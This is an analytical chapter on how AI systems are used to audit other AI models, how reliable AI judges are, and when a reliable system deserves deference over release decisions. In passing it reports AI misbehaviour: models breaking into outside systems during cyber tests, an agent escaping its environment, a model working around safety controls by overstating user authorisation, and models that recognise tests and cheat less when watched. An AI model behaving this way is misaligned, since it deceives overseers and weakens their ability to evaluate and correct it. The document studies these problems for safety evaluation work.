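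Suppose a company hires an auditor to confirm that its safeguards operate as it describes. The auditor does so, and the company advertises the model as "independently audited". Even if every statement in the audit report is true, many customers will take the phrase to mean that an outsider judged the model safe to release, when no outsider did. The audit has then increased the company's descriptive legitimacy without giving people a good reason to accept its right to decide.

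Most of the arrangements of 2026 fall between these two cases. METR's work is much better than the second, because it has published conclusions that Anthropic must have disliked, but it falls well short of the first, because nobody outside Anthropic has to act on them. A voluntary audit is still better than none, as long as people don't mistake it for permission.

An audit will face its hardest test when the auditor objects to a release that the company badly wants to make. If the company goes ahead, the public should at least be able to read the objection before the release. Contracts with embedded evaluators could guarantee this now by letting the evaluators publish a short warning without waiting for the company to finish its redactions.

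## How AI systems are used to assess AI systems

In an *AI-assisted assessment*, AI systems generate tests, grade behaviour or draft conclusions about another AI system. Companies now use AI for much of their testing and for much of the reading of the transcripts it produces. A *transcript* is the record of what a model wrote and did in one session. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for incidents this year, and one person working full-time would need more than 4,000 years to read them at a minute each. When Anthropic released its auditing tool Petri in October 2025, it explained that models can behave in far more ways than researchers can test by hand.

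### From a scenario to a risk report

An assessment with a tool like Petri starts with a short description of a situation. For example, a model might be repairing a company's billing software under orders not to open customer records, even though opening them would be the fastest way to finish. An AI system called the auditor turns this into a full scenario. It writes the model's instructions, plays an impatient manager and makes up the results of the model's commands, so no real customer is involved. If the first approach reveals nothing, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another.

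A second AI system, the *judge*, then reads the transcript and scores it, for instance on whether the model opened the records and whether it lied about doing so. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of Anthropic's method for its Mythos Preview model, lists about 1,150 handwritten descriptions, 2,300 sessions and roughly 30 scored qualities, which makes about 69,000 scores. People read a sample of the transcripts to check the scores, and the results go into the company's risk report and its *system card*, the document it publishes with a new model.

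Petri looks for many kinds of problems, while Bloom, which Anthropic released in December 2025, measures a single behaviour. A researcher describes the behaviour, such as flattering users, and Bloom generates scenarios, runs them and reports how often the behaviour appears and how severe it is. Anthropic compared Bloom's scores with human grades for 40 transcripts. The best judge model had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human grades, where 1 would mean that both ranked the transcripts in the same order. But a judge that scored every transcript two points too low would also get a 1. A high rank correlation is therefore good evidence that the judge's comparisons are reliable, but weak evidence that it can tell whether a model is below a fixed limit.

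Outsiders can use these tools too. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute built tests with an early version of Petri, and that Anthropic handed the tool's development to a nonprofit in May. This makes it easier for a regulator to run the same audit as the company, provided the company gives it access to the model.

### What people still decide

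Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that the model behaved slightly worse than Opus 5 and better than the previous Mythos on the automated audit. The audit can rank the three models but can't determine whether the best of them is good enough to release. Anthropic's staff made that decision, with some input from outside testers.

Anthropic also decided how much the audit should count. In July, it called Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on this audit. A month later, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because its models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low". Anthropic was right to give a few real incidents more weight than good scores in simulated ones.

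Sometimes two automated measurements disagree and a person has to choose between them. For Opus 4.8, one measure suggested that the model mentioned being tested more often than its recent predecessors, while another, Petri, suggested the opposite. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic concluded Petri was wrong. This counts in Anthropic's favour, since it rejected the more reassuring result. Another company could reject the worrying result instead, so companies should say in advance which measure they will rely on.

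AI systems have also begun to comment on the conclusions of assessments. The Mythos 5.1 system card includes Claude's review of Anthropic's alignment assessment. Such a review may catch mistakes, but it doesn't make anyone answerable for the result.

### How often auditors find planted flaws

Researchers can test an AI auditor by giving it a model with a flaw they planted. In July 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported that a single agent identified the hidden goal of a specially trained model in 13% of attempts. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Bloom did better on an easier task, in which it was told which odd behavior to look for. It distinguished nine of ten models instructed to behave oddly from normal models.

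*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer test, in which a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and didn't flag either of two harmless ones.

Three models are too few to give a reliable detection rate. A method that catches only half of all saboteurs would still catch all three one time in eight. The researchers also hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. The result is decent evidence that an audit would detect a model that openly worked against its developer. It doesn't show how well an audit would detect a model that concealed its aims, or how well the agent would have done without the person.

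### How to check a judge

The simplest check on a judge is to have people grade some of the same transcripts and count how often they agree with the judge. This *raw agreement* can be misleading, because two graders who both accept most transcripts will often agree by chance.

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes an automated gate that decided whether each new version of a marketing chatbot a company was developing could go ahead. To check the gate, two people graded 60 of the chatbot's answers without seeing the gate's verdicts. The first person agreed with the gate on 66.7% of them.

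The gate had accepted 40 of the 60 answers, and the published figures imply that this person accepted 48. Suppose the two had handed out those verdicts at random. They would both have accepted an answer 53.3% of the time (⅔ × 0.8) and both rejected it 6.7% of the time (⅓ × 0.2), so they would have agreed on 60% of answers anyway. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the graders used:

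**kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

The first person's kappa is (0.667 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or about 0.17, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The second person agreed with the gate on 63.3% of answers, close to the first person's 66.7%, but their kappa was exactly 0. They rejected 10% of the answers the gate had accepted and 10% of those it had rejected, so knowing the gate's verdict didn't help predict theirs.

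A low kappa doesn't show which grader is wrong. Of the 20 answers the gate failed, it rejected 16 for being too slow, which people who saw only the text couldn't know. Maiorano also tried an AI judge that read the text, as the people did. Its kappa was 0.44 with the first person and 0.15 with the second, while the two people's kappa with each other was only 0.36. A company that hired only the first person would have thought much better of its judge than one that hired only the second. People who disagree this much need a clearer standard before they can use their grades to check a machine.

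This was a small study of a marketing chatbot, so its results are weak evidence of how well judges grade frontier models. But the same arithmetic applies to any judge, and if a company reports only raw agreement, readers cannot interpret it.

### Correcting the judge's count

Suppose an AI judge reads 10,000 transcripts from a new model and flags 4% of them as cases where the model deceived a user. The company picks 400 of the 10,000 transcripts at random, and people grade them without seeing the judge's verdicts.

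| | People flag | People don't flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge flags** | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| **Judge doesn't flag** | 16 | 364 | 380 |
| **Total** | 28 | 372 | 400 |

The AI judge missed 16 of the 28 deceptions that people found in these transcripts. The judge and the people agree on 94% of the transcripts, with a respectable kappa of 0.47, but almost all of the agreement comes from transcripts in which neither found deception.

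If the people are right, we can use the sample to correct the judge's total. People flagged 7% of the sample and the judge flagged 5%, so the judge's count was two percentage points too low. Adding this to its figure for all 10,000 transcripts gives:

**4% + (7% − 5%) = 6%**

The sample happened to contain more suspicious transcripts than usual. The judge flagged 5% of it, compared with 4% of the whole set. The correction allows for this difference, whereas using the people's 7% directly would not.

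The 6% is still uncertain, because another 400 transcripts would have produced a slightly different estimate. The standard error can be calculated by scoring each transcript +1 if only the people flagged it, −1 if only the judge did, and 0 otherwise. The average score is 0.02, and the variance is 24/400 − 0.02², or 0.0596. Dividing the variance by 400 and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 6%, from roughly 3.6% to 8.4%.

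With the people's grades alone, the company's margin of error would have been 2.5 points instead of 2.4, so the judge's 10,000 verdicts added very little precision. Giving the verdicts about half as much weight in the correction would reduce the margin to 2.2 points. A judge has to agree with people much more closely than this one does before it can replace many of their grades.

The correction can still change a decision. If a legislature had set a limit of 5%, the model would pass on the judge's figure and fail on the corrected one. But the interval includes values on both sides of the limit, so the evidence doesn't establish whether the model meets it. People would have to grade about 2,300 transcripts to reduce the margin of error to one percentage point. Whoever sets the limit should also say what happens if the interval still includes it, since that depends on whether it is worse to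 pass a model that exceeds the limit or fail one that meets it.

Random samples also often miss rare events. If only five of the 10,000 transcripts show something seriously dangerous, a sample of 400 has an 18% chance of including any of them. People should also read every transcript that the judge marks as severe, but keep those transcripts separate from the random sample, because mixing them in would make the model look worse than it is.

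### When the judge's error changes with the model

Grading hundreds of transcripts for every release is slow, so a company might want to measure its judge's errors once and reuse the correction for the next model. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) shows why the reused correction can be badly wrong even if nobody changes the judge.

Li collected the work of 35 coding agents on 250 real software problems. Running each program's tests showed whether a fix worked. Three AI judges assessed the proposed fixes without seeing the test results. For the median agent, two of the judges accepted about 66% of the fixes that had failed the tests, and the third accepted 40%.

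On the same problems, the judges also accepted failed fixes from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than failed fixes from the weaker half. The same pattern appeared in a second group of eight agents. Stronger agents' mistakes may look more like correct work, but the study doesn't establish the cause. Showing the judges an agent's closing message made no measurable difference on average, which counts against the explanation that judges accept failed fixes because the agent says it succeeded.

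This matters because a new release is usually more capable than the last. Li compared 20 pairs of older and newer versions using each of the three judges. Correcting the newer version's score with the judge's error rates on the older one increased the error in 59 of the 60 comparisons, and the average error rose from 3.8 points to 19.5.

A simplified example shows how correcting a judge's scores can make a comparison between two versions much less accurate. Suppose the old and new versions both succeed half the time. The judge accepts 80% of good work from either version, but it accepts 50% of the old version's bad work and 60% of the new version's. It therefore scores the old version at 65% and the new one at 70%, a false improvement of five points. The usual correction subtracts the rate at which the judge accepts bad work, then divides by the difference between its acceptance rates for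 good and bad work. If the correction uses error rates measured on the old version, the new version's corrected score is (70 − 50) / (80 − 50), or 67%. The old version's corrected score is 50%, so the false improvement grows to 17 points. The correction magnifies changes in the judge's errors more when the judge is worse at telling good work from bad, because the denominator is smaller.

Even without this correction, the judges were sometimes too confident. In eight of the 60 comparisons, a judge's results indicated a clear improvement that the tests didn't confirm. For one new configuration of a Claude model, two judges' results showed gains of 8 and 10 points, while the tests showed a loss of 0.4.

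The most striking apparent mistake came from a separate experiment with customer-service agents. One judge rated an agent 17.8 points better than its rival, while the official score put it 9 points worse. The written policy told agents not to use a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn. The judge penalised the rival for constantly breaking this rule, but the official score depended only on whether the customer's records ended up correct. The judge may have been right by the written policy, so someone has to choose the standard before anyone can measure the judge's error.

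Li recommends drawing a fresh random sample for every release and labelling it with tests or expert review. Tests are enough for much coding work, but people have to grade the new model's transcripts to determine whether it deceived someone or tried to avoid oversight, because no test can settle those questions.

The study's tests make mistakes. Another AI system reviewed fixes that had failed the tests but that most of the judges had accepted, and it disputed the test result for 23% of them. The link between stronger agents and more false acceptances remained after an adjustment for such mistakes. A review by human programmers hasn't yet produced any labels. The study also covers only coding, customer service and web tasks, so we can't assume that judges of deception have errors of the same size. This is another reason to collect fresh labels, because without them nobody would know how large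 those errors are.

### Errors that judges, models and people share

Using several AI judges instead of one helps only when they don't all make the same mistakes, as with a panel of human experts. In Li's coding study, a majority vote of the three judges was off by an average of 4.3 points, slightly worse than the 3.8 for single judges. The judges tended to make the same mistakes, so voting did not correct them. In the customer-service experiment, their errors ran in different directions and partly cancelled out.

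AI models often make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each had picked at random from three wrong answers, they would have matched a third of the time. Some of the overlap is unsurprising, because certain wrong answers are more plausible than others. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Using a rival company's model as the judge is therefore a sensible precaution, but it may give less protection than it seems to.

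Goel and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. This differs from favouring a model because of its name, which Anthropic has tested for by telling Claude judges that Claude had written a transcript. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of the results, this changed the scores of its stronger models by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. That is reassuring about favouritism, but an impartial judge can still overlook a flaw it shares with the model it is grading.

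Models also help build the tests. O'Brien notes in *Evaluation Awareness* that developers used Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to debug the software for evaluating those same models. An accidental error in that software could affect every result, and a misaligned model could interfere deliberately. Another system, or preferably a person, should check any changes a model makes to its own test.

Human graders don't necessarily solve the problem, because they can miss the same things as the judge. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2025) studied models trained on human approval, a common way to make chatbots more helpful. After this training, the models were no more correct, but people working under time limits were more likely to accept their wrong answers, by 24 percentage points on a reading task and 18 on a programming task.

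The correction to the judge's count can't detect this kind of error. Suppose the model in the earlier example deceives users in 10% of transcripts, but in 4% of all transcripts the deception is too subtle for either the judge or the human readers to notice. The corrected figure will be about 6% however many transcripts people read. Reading more would narrow the interval around 6% and make people more confident in a figure that is too low.

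Evaluators can look for errors that graders share by adding transcripts with known deceptions and counting how many the graders catch. They can also use evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of the transcripts. For example, if a model reports that it did not access customer records, evaluators can check that claim against a log of the files the model opened.

### Models that recognise tests

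Even if the judge and the human graders made no mistakes, their figures would measure only how the model behaved in the audit. A model that can detect that it is being audited, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*, may behave differently elsewhere.

O'Brien cites testing by the UK AI Security Institute in which Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified fewer evaluations but said so more often. People who rely only on what a model writes will therefore miss most cases in which it recognizes an evaluation.

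The newest figures are for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic had an AI investigator examine the model's internal signals as well as the text. In 43% of audit transcripts, the investigator linked the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the system card gives little or no indication of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. That is a fair complaint, because a model that stops lying when it notices a test is much more worrying than one that double-checks its sums.

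The rate of misconduct in tests a model doesn't recognise depends heavily on how much recognising a test changes its behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of test sessions and recognises 80% of sessions as tests. If it behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, all of its misconduct comes from the other 20% of sessions, where the rate is 5%. If recognising a test has no effect on its behaviour, the rate is 1% whether or not it recognises the test.

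Recognising a test seems to have had only a small effect on how Opus 4.6 behaved. Anthropic suppressed the model's internal signals connected with recognising a test and ran the audit again. The model became modestly more willing to help with misuse, with limited effects on other tests, according to Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.6*. This experiment is better evidence than a count of how often a model notices a test, because it changed the model's awareness and measured the effect on its behaviour.

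Reassuring results from older models may not hold for newer ones. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task on which they were known to cheat, and sometimes added a line telling them it was part of a benchmark. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a low cheating rate on an obvious test is weak evidence about how Fable 5.2 behaves in ordinary use.

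Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added features to make tests more realistic, along with 70 new scenarios. A clean result from a more realistic test is more informative, but still not conclusive. Barnett and Thiergart point out that tempting a model to misbehave can reveal misalignment but can't prove that the model is aligned. They add that evaluators only test for the dangers they have thought of, which is also true of the people who write an auditor's scenarios.

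Companies can supplement their tests by monitoring real work. Anthropic found that, during internal use, Mythos 5.1 worked around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, sometimes by overstating what a user had authorised. Monitoring real work doesn't depend on a convincing simulation, but it finds misconduct only once it has begun, and the 0.01% figure includes only the cases it caught. To estimate how many it missed, people would have to grade a random sample of the sessions it didn't flag.

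## When a record of reliability is reason enough to defer

AI-assisted assessments make mistakes, but so do the people who would otherwise judge a model. Someone impressed by a system's results might argue for letting it decide which models a company may release:

1. The system makes fewer mistakes about releases than the people who decide now.
2. People should follow the procedure that makes fewer mistakes.
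3. Therefore, the system should decide.

This is the argument from expertise applied to a machine. It is stronger in one way, because testers can run a system on thousands of old cases in an afternoon, and a panel of professors would not agree to that much testing.

The weak point is the word "follow" in the second premise, which can mean believing or obeying. If a weather service predicts storms better than you do, you should believe its forecast, but that doesn't give it the right to decide whether you postpone your wedding. Similarly, if a system estimates a 3% chance that a model is dangerous, and its risk estimates are better than a panel's, the panel should probably believe it. Someone with the right to set a risk threshold would still have to decide whether 3% is too high.

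So reliability alone is a reason to defer about what to believe, but a right to decide must come from another source. A legislature could grant an AI system some power to decide, and the system's reliability would be a good reason to do so. The strength of that reason depends on the kind of decision and on the system's record.

### Replacing your own judgement or adding to it

People who believe a reliable system still have to decide what to do with their own opinions. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) discusses *AI preemptionism*, the view that a reliable system's verdict should replace your own reasons rather than be added to them.

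The case for this view is mostly arithmetic. Suppose a system classifies 95% of models correctly as safe or dangerous, an official classifies 80% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 23 of every 100 models, and the system will be correct on 19 of those. An official who sides with the system in a random half of the disagreements will be right 87.5% of the time, while one who always defers will be right 95% of the time.

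Chess offers some support for deferring to a reliable system. According to Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), top-ranked players may be at a disadvantage when they team up with a computer because they are too inclined to second-guess it.

But officials can overrule the system only when they have information it lacks, such as that the developer changed the model after the tests. Suppose this happens in four cases out of 100, and the system is wrong in three of the four. Overruling it in just those four cases prevents three mistakes and causes one, so the total number of errors falls from five to three.

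Lange therefore prefers to treat the system's verdict as one strong reason among others. The user defers by default, but withholds deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same error.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

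This is closer to preemptionism than Lange's description suggests, because the user still defers whenever none of the four exceptions applies. For release decisions, though, the first exception could apply almost every time. A new frontier model is usually more capable than the models used to validate the system, and Li's study of coding agents found that AI judges' errors can change with the ability of the model they grade. Lange thinks few current AI systems meet the conditions for this kind of deference anyway.

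Lange also argues that weighing a system's verdicts, instead of just accepting them, keeps human experts in practice. That seems optimistic if they overrule the system four times in 100. An agency could do more to preserve their skills by having them judge a random sample of cases before seeing the system's answers. This would also show whether the system still outperforms them.

### Danaher's worry about rule by algorithm

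Danaher calls a system of government *algocratic* if algorithms organise the information behind its decisions and so limit what people in it can do, even if people still give the final approval. He argues that legitimate procedures must let people take part in decisions and understand them. In his view, growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder and therefore threatens legitimacy, even if the decisions improve.

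In Amazon's warehouses, an algorithm assigns each item to wherever there is shelf space, so a book might sit next to a blender. The workers know that this saves space, but they can't find anything without the algorithm's directions. An agency that reviews AI models could gradually become as dependent on a system of its own. It might first use the system to sort documents, then to rank risks, then to draft a recommendation, until nobody on staff could assess a model without it.

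Danaher doesn't settle the matter by results, because a court could then justify cruelty to witnesses if it led to more accurate verdicts. But Danaher doesn't want to abolish these systems, which can find tax evasion that overworked officials would miss and may be less biased than the officials. Danaher also doesn't expect human review to solve the problem, because the reviewers may be unable to understand the system, and if only a few specialists can, the power passes to them.

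The argument is weaker if understanding comes in degrees. Chomanski (2022), in *Legitimacy and automated decisions*, suggests that people's inability to understand a decision counts against its legitimacy, but that a government can outweigh this with a good enough justification. That is more plausible than an absolute requirement that people understand decisions, which would also condemn much of what central banks do. Human judges are hard to understand too. Chomanski imagines a queen trying a criminal case who is not fully rational and is influenced by things unrelated to the evidence.

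However, Chomanski also criticises governments for openness that few citizens can use. In another example, a city invites everyone to a public consultation but holds it somewhere that people can reach only by helicopter. A government does something similar when it publishes an algorithm that few citizens could spare the time to understand. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* likewise argues that transparency about algorithms can leave people dependent on experts, and that explanations should instead help the public scrutinise those in power.

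Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies more radically that opacity undermines legitimacy only because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of rulers' obligations to the public, and that algorithms don't seem to have such obligations. That may be true of a machine that governs alone, but the argument doesn't help an agency that relies on a machine, because the agency still has its own obligations.

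The agency may not have to explain every output. Lazar thinks explaining the system as a whole can sometimes be enough, depending on the stakes and on what is feasible. That is probably enough for a monitor that pauses hundreds of jobs a week. Frontier releases are far less frequent and each matters much more, so the public should get an explanation of each one.

### When people can't judge the system

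These replies assume that someone can tell whether the system does its job. Rost argues that theories of legitimate authority have always relied on *cognitive comparability*, a rough similarity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. To see what happens without it, Rost imagines a superintelligent system that has a limited role in government and that people have the legal right to overrule.

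Some systems are hard to understand for reasons that people could fix. For example, outsiders couldn't examine COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending, because its maker treated it as a trade secret. But a superintelligent system might disclose everything and still use reasoning that no human could follow. Citizens then couldn't judge its justifications, and their legal power to overrule it would help little because they wouldn't know when to use it.

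They might still judge it by its results, which is all that Raz's theory of authority seems to require. Rost sees two obstacles. The system changes the world in which people measure its performance, and it may be able to influence the measurements. The first would affect even a fairly simple system that decided on releases. If it blocked a model, nobody would find out whether the model would have done harm. A system that blocked every model would never cause a disaster by approving one, so its safety record would look perfect.

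Critics could object that Rost judges the machine by democratic standards it was bound to fail. Rost replies that existing institutions get varied results under the same standards, and that central banks, for instance, do fairly well on accountability. So an institution can be run by experts and still meet some of the standards. But this doesn't fully answer the objection, because the imagined system fails by being beyond human understanding, and none of those institutions is.

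Rost's argument applies only in part to current systems for assessing AI, because people can still check much of their work. It also has an important exception, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, so people can sometimes rely on a result without being able to match the intelligence that produced it. Rost partly acknowledges this by suggesting that such a system should work only where people can assess the outcomes.

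### Machine verdicts that people already accept

Mathematics has the clearest examples. A *proof checker* is a program that tests whether every step of a proof follows from the previous steps under fixed rules. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. After years of work, the referees said they were 99% certain it was correct but couldn't check all of it. Hales then led a project to write the proof in a form a proof checker could test, which finished in 2014.

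Mathematicians accept a computer-checked proof because the part of the program that does the checking is small enough for experts to inspect, and they can also run the proof through another checker. It doesn't matter whether a person or a machine wrote the proof. But the checker confirms only the statement it receives. If someone has written a definition incorrectly, the checker may correctly verify a different theorem from the one they meant to prove.

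When two airliners are on course to collide, a system called TCAS tells the pilots to climb or descend. In July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo plane were converging over southern Germany. TCAS told the Russian crew to climb, but the air traffic controller told them to descend. They descended, and so did the cargo plane, as its own TCAS instructed. The planes collided, killing all 71 people on board.

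The collision showed that countries were giving their pilots different advice about whether to follow TCAS or the controller, as FlightGlobal, an aviation news site, reported. That August, the UN's aviation agency told governments in a letter to make sure pilots follow TCAS even if the controller says otherwise. The letter, ICAO's *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002), gives two reasons. The controller may not know what instruction TCAS has given, and if both aircraft have the system, the two units coordinate so that one crew climbs while the other descends. A pilot who ignores the instruction can leave the other aircraft with less protection than if the pilot's own plane had no TCAS.

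TCAS overrides the controller only within narrow limits. It gives these instructions 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest to each other, and gives none below about 1,000 feet. Warnings that the plane is about to hit the ground take priority over them. TCAS can also issue milder alerts about nearby traffic, but EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Bulletin 19* says these don't allow a pilot to depart from the controller's instructions.

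Pilots keep some discretion even within those limits. Guidance from IATA, the airlines' trade association, lets them refuse an instruction that would endanger the aircraft. The FAA's *TTP Industry Alert Bulletin* (2022) adds an exception for crews who have definitely seen the other plane and can be sure of staying clear of it. A crew that doesn't respond takes responsibility for keeping the aircraft apart.

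Good evidence supports giving TCAS this much power. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025) reports that mid-air collisions involving jet airliners have become nearly 100 times rarer since 1970, falling to about one in 650 million flight hours, while traffic has grown eightfold. Radar, training and air traffic control also improved, so TCAS explains only part of the decline. But EUROCONTROL's *The European Experience in the Implementation of ACAS II* also finds a significant safety benefit, based on safety studies and experience in service.

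TCAS is an imperfect precedent for AI because engineers wrote it as explicit rules that other engineers can read. Still, TCAS and the proof checker suggest what makes deference reasonable. People agree on the aim, whether that is a valid proof or avoiding a collision, and they can check the answers. Circumstances change slowly, and people can usually correct an error before it does more harm. Deferring to TCAS also required a long record of comparable cases, while the proof checker hardly needs one because people can inspect how it works.

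### How release decisions compare

Release decisions have an agreed aim only once a legislature has set a risk threshold for the system to apply.

Answers that anyone can check are harder to arrange. Tests can show whether a model can break into a particular network, but calling a model "safe to release" is a prediction about everything that millions of users might do with it.

Comparable cases are scarce, because there are few frontier releases and each model differs from the last. A record of correct decisions about chatbots provides little evidence of reliability in decisions about agents that can work unsupervised for a week. Conditions are also unstable. Katz and colleagues explain that TCAS was designed around the air traffic of the 1990s, and that it has produced many nuisance alerts as the skies have become more crowded. That took decades, whereas a system for judging AI models could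 be out of date within months. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns that statistical arguments about safety are sensitive to the assumptions that conditions are stable and cases are independent.

A company can correct a mistaken release only if the model runs on its own servers, and even then it can't undo the harm the model has already done.

### What 30 safe releases would show

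Suppose an AI system has approved 30 comparable models and none has caused a catastrophe. This sounds reassuring. To see how much it proves, let p be the chance that an approved model causes a catastrophe, and assume that this chance is the same for every model and that the cases are independent. The probability of 30 releases without a catastrophe is then (1 − p)³⁰. The highest value of p that would still produce such a record at least 5% of the time is:

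**p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%**

The 95% upper bound on the risk is 9.5%. The true risk may be much lower, but the record can't rule out a risk that high with the usual degree of confidence.

To show in the same way that the risk is below 1 in 1,000, the system would need about 3,000 approvals without a catastrophe, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. If developers released 50 comparable models a year, that would take 60 years, and the models would have stopped being comparable long before then.

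The record also does little to distinguish a tolerable risk from an intolerable one. If the true risk were 1% per release, there would be a 74% chance of 30 releases without a catastrophe. If it were 0.1%, the chance would be 97%. Someone who initially thought these two risks equally likely should now give the lower one a 57% probability. Yet at 50 releases a year, a 1% risk means a catastrophe every two years on average, and a 0.1% risk means one every 20 years.

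Even a much longer record might not show that the system is any good. If all 30 models were harmless, a system that approved every model would have the same record. To find out whether a system can recognise dangerous models, people have to test it on some, as researchers do when they plant flaws for an AI auditor to find.

### Near misses, simulations and mechanisms

Supporters of automated decisions can reply that evidence about AI can come from sources other than a count of disasters. Engineers don't test a bridge design by building 3,000 copies and counting how many collapse. They know how steel behaves, and they can notice a crack before the bridge collapses.

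Aviation relies heavily on near misses to measure safety. At current traffic levels, jet airliners would collide in mid-air about once every nine years, too rarely for anyone to learn much by counting collisions. CANSO's *Air Navigation Safety Performance* (2026) explains that air traffic organisations have instead recorded when aircraft got closer together than the rules allow. It also says new methods can find risky encounters in which aircraft stayed the required distance apart, so even a well-established substitute measure can miss some danger.

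AI has near misses too, such as agents that escape from test environments, but it is hard to know how often one would turn into a catastrophe. If a company had 20 escapes in a year and one escape in 1,000 led to a catastrophe, its yearly risk would be about 2%. If one in 100 did, the risk would be about 18%. Nobody has the data to choose between these figures. Near misses are still very useful for showing that something is wrong, but a lack of them is less informative, especially if the company's monitoring is poor.

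Better tests can provide a lot of evidence from a few trials. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the example of an attack that works on 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of safe ones. If a model resists it, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. If a dangerous model gave a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable model half as often, a fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 harmless answers to provide as much evidence.

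Kaur's percentages are only illustrations. To measure the real ones, evaluators would need models already known to be safe or dangerous. The result depends heavily on these percentages. If the attack worked on 85% of safe models instead of 10%, a model's resistance would reduce the odds of danger by a factor of only 1.5. Repeating the attack may not help much if the model recognises it as a test, because every repetition could then mislead in the same way.

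Simulations have a similar weakness. Aviation researchers can simulate huge numbers of encounters because they understand how aircraft move, but people are less predictable. TCAS is designed for pilots to respond within five seconds. SESAR's *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA* found that pilots often don't respond exactly as intended, which reduces the system's benefit. A simulation of a frontier release has to predict how both the model and its users will behave, including users trying to misuse it.

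Understanding mechanisms is the best substitute for a long record. At present, the most convincing argument of this kind is that a model lacks the ability to cause a particular harm. If a model knows too little biology to help anyone make a weapon, nobody needs a record of 3,000 releases to conclude that it won't. METR relied mainly on such limits when it agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was low. The argument gets weaker as models improve, and researchers can't yet replace it with a full explanation of why a capable model behaves as it does.

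So the reply is partly right, because these kinds of evidence together could justify an estimate far below 9.5%. But the case for the automated system would then rest on expert opinion instead of its record, and experts disagree about questions such as how many escapes lead to disaster or how well a test separates safe models from dangerous ones. This evidence belongs in a safety case that people can question before they decide, and it is not strong enough to justify letting a system approve frontier releases by itself.

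### The power to stop and the power to approve

Many smaller decisions are better suited to automation. OpenAI's staff took hours to stop the agent that escaped in September, but an automated monitor with the power to halt the job could have done so within a minute of detecting the escape. The staff would almost certainly have agreed on the aim, and they could have read the logs afterwards to check whether the halt was justified.

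A monitor can be useful for this even if most of its halts are mistakes. Suppose it watches 10,000 jobs a day, one of which is dangerous. It catches 90% of dangerous jobs and wrongly halts 0.5% of the others. That is about 50 false halts a day, and fewer than 2% of its halts are justified. Nobody should punish an engineer on the basis of such a halt. But if each job takes 15 minutes to check and restart, the halts take up less than 13 hours of staff time a day, which is worthwhile if a missed job could break into a hospital's computers. The greater danger may be that staff get so used to false alarms that they restart jobs without checking them. Katz and colleagues describe the same problem with pilots, who may lose trust in a system that keeps warning them unnecessarily.

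A system could also block a release until people have reviewed it. There are far fewer releases than jobs, so its record would grow slowly, but a mistake would usually cause only a delay. People would also find out about many of its mistakes, because developers would complain about a wrongful block and someone would have to look at the evidence, whereas nobody complains about a wrongful approval until the model does harm.

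| Decision | What happens if the system is wrong | Case for automating it |
|---|---|---|
| Halt a research job | Staff check the job and restart it | Strong |
| Block a release until people review it | The launch is late | Good, if the review is prompt |
| Restart a halted job | The danger resumes, though a monitor may catch it again | Good for minor alerts only |
| Shut down a model that hospitals rely on | Patients may suffer before staff can restore it | Weak without a backup |
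| Approve a release on the company's servers | The model may do harm before the company withdraws it | Weak for frontier models |
| Approve the release of an open model | Nobody can recall the copies | Very weak |

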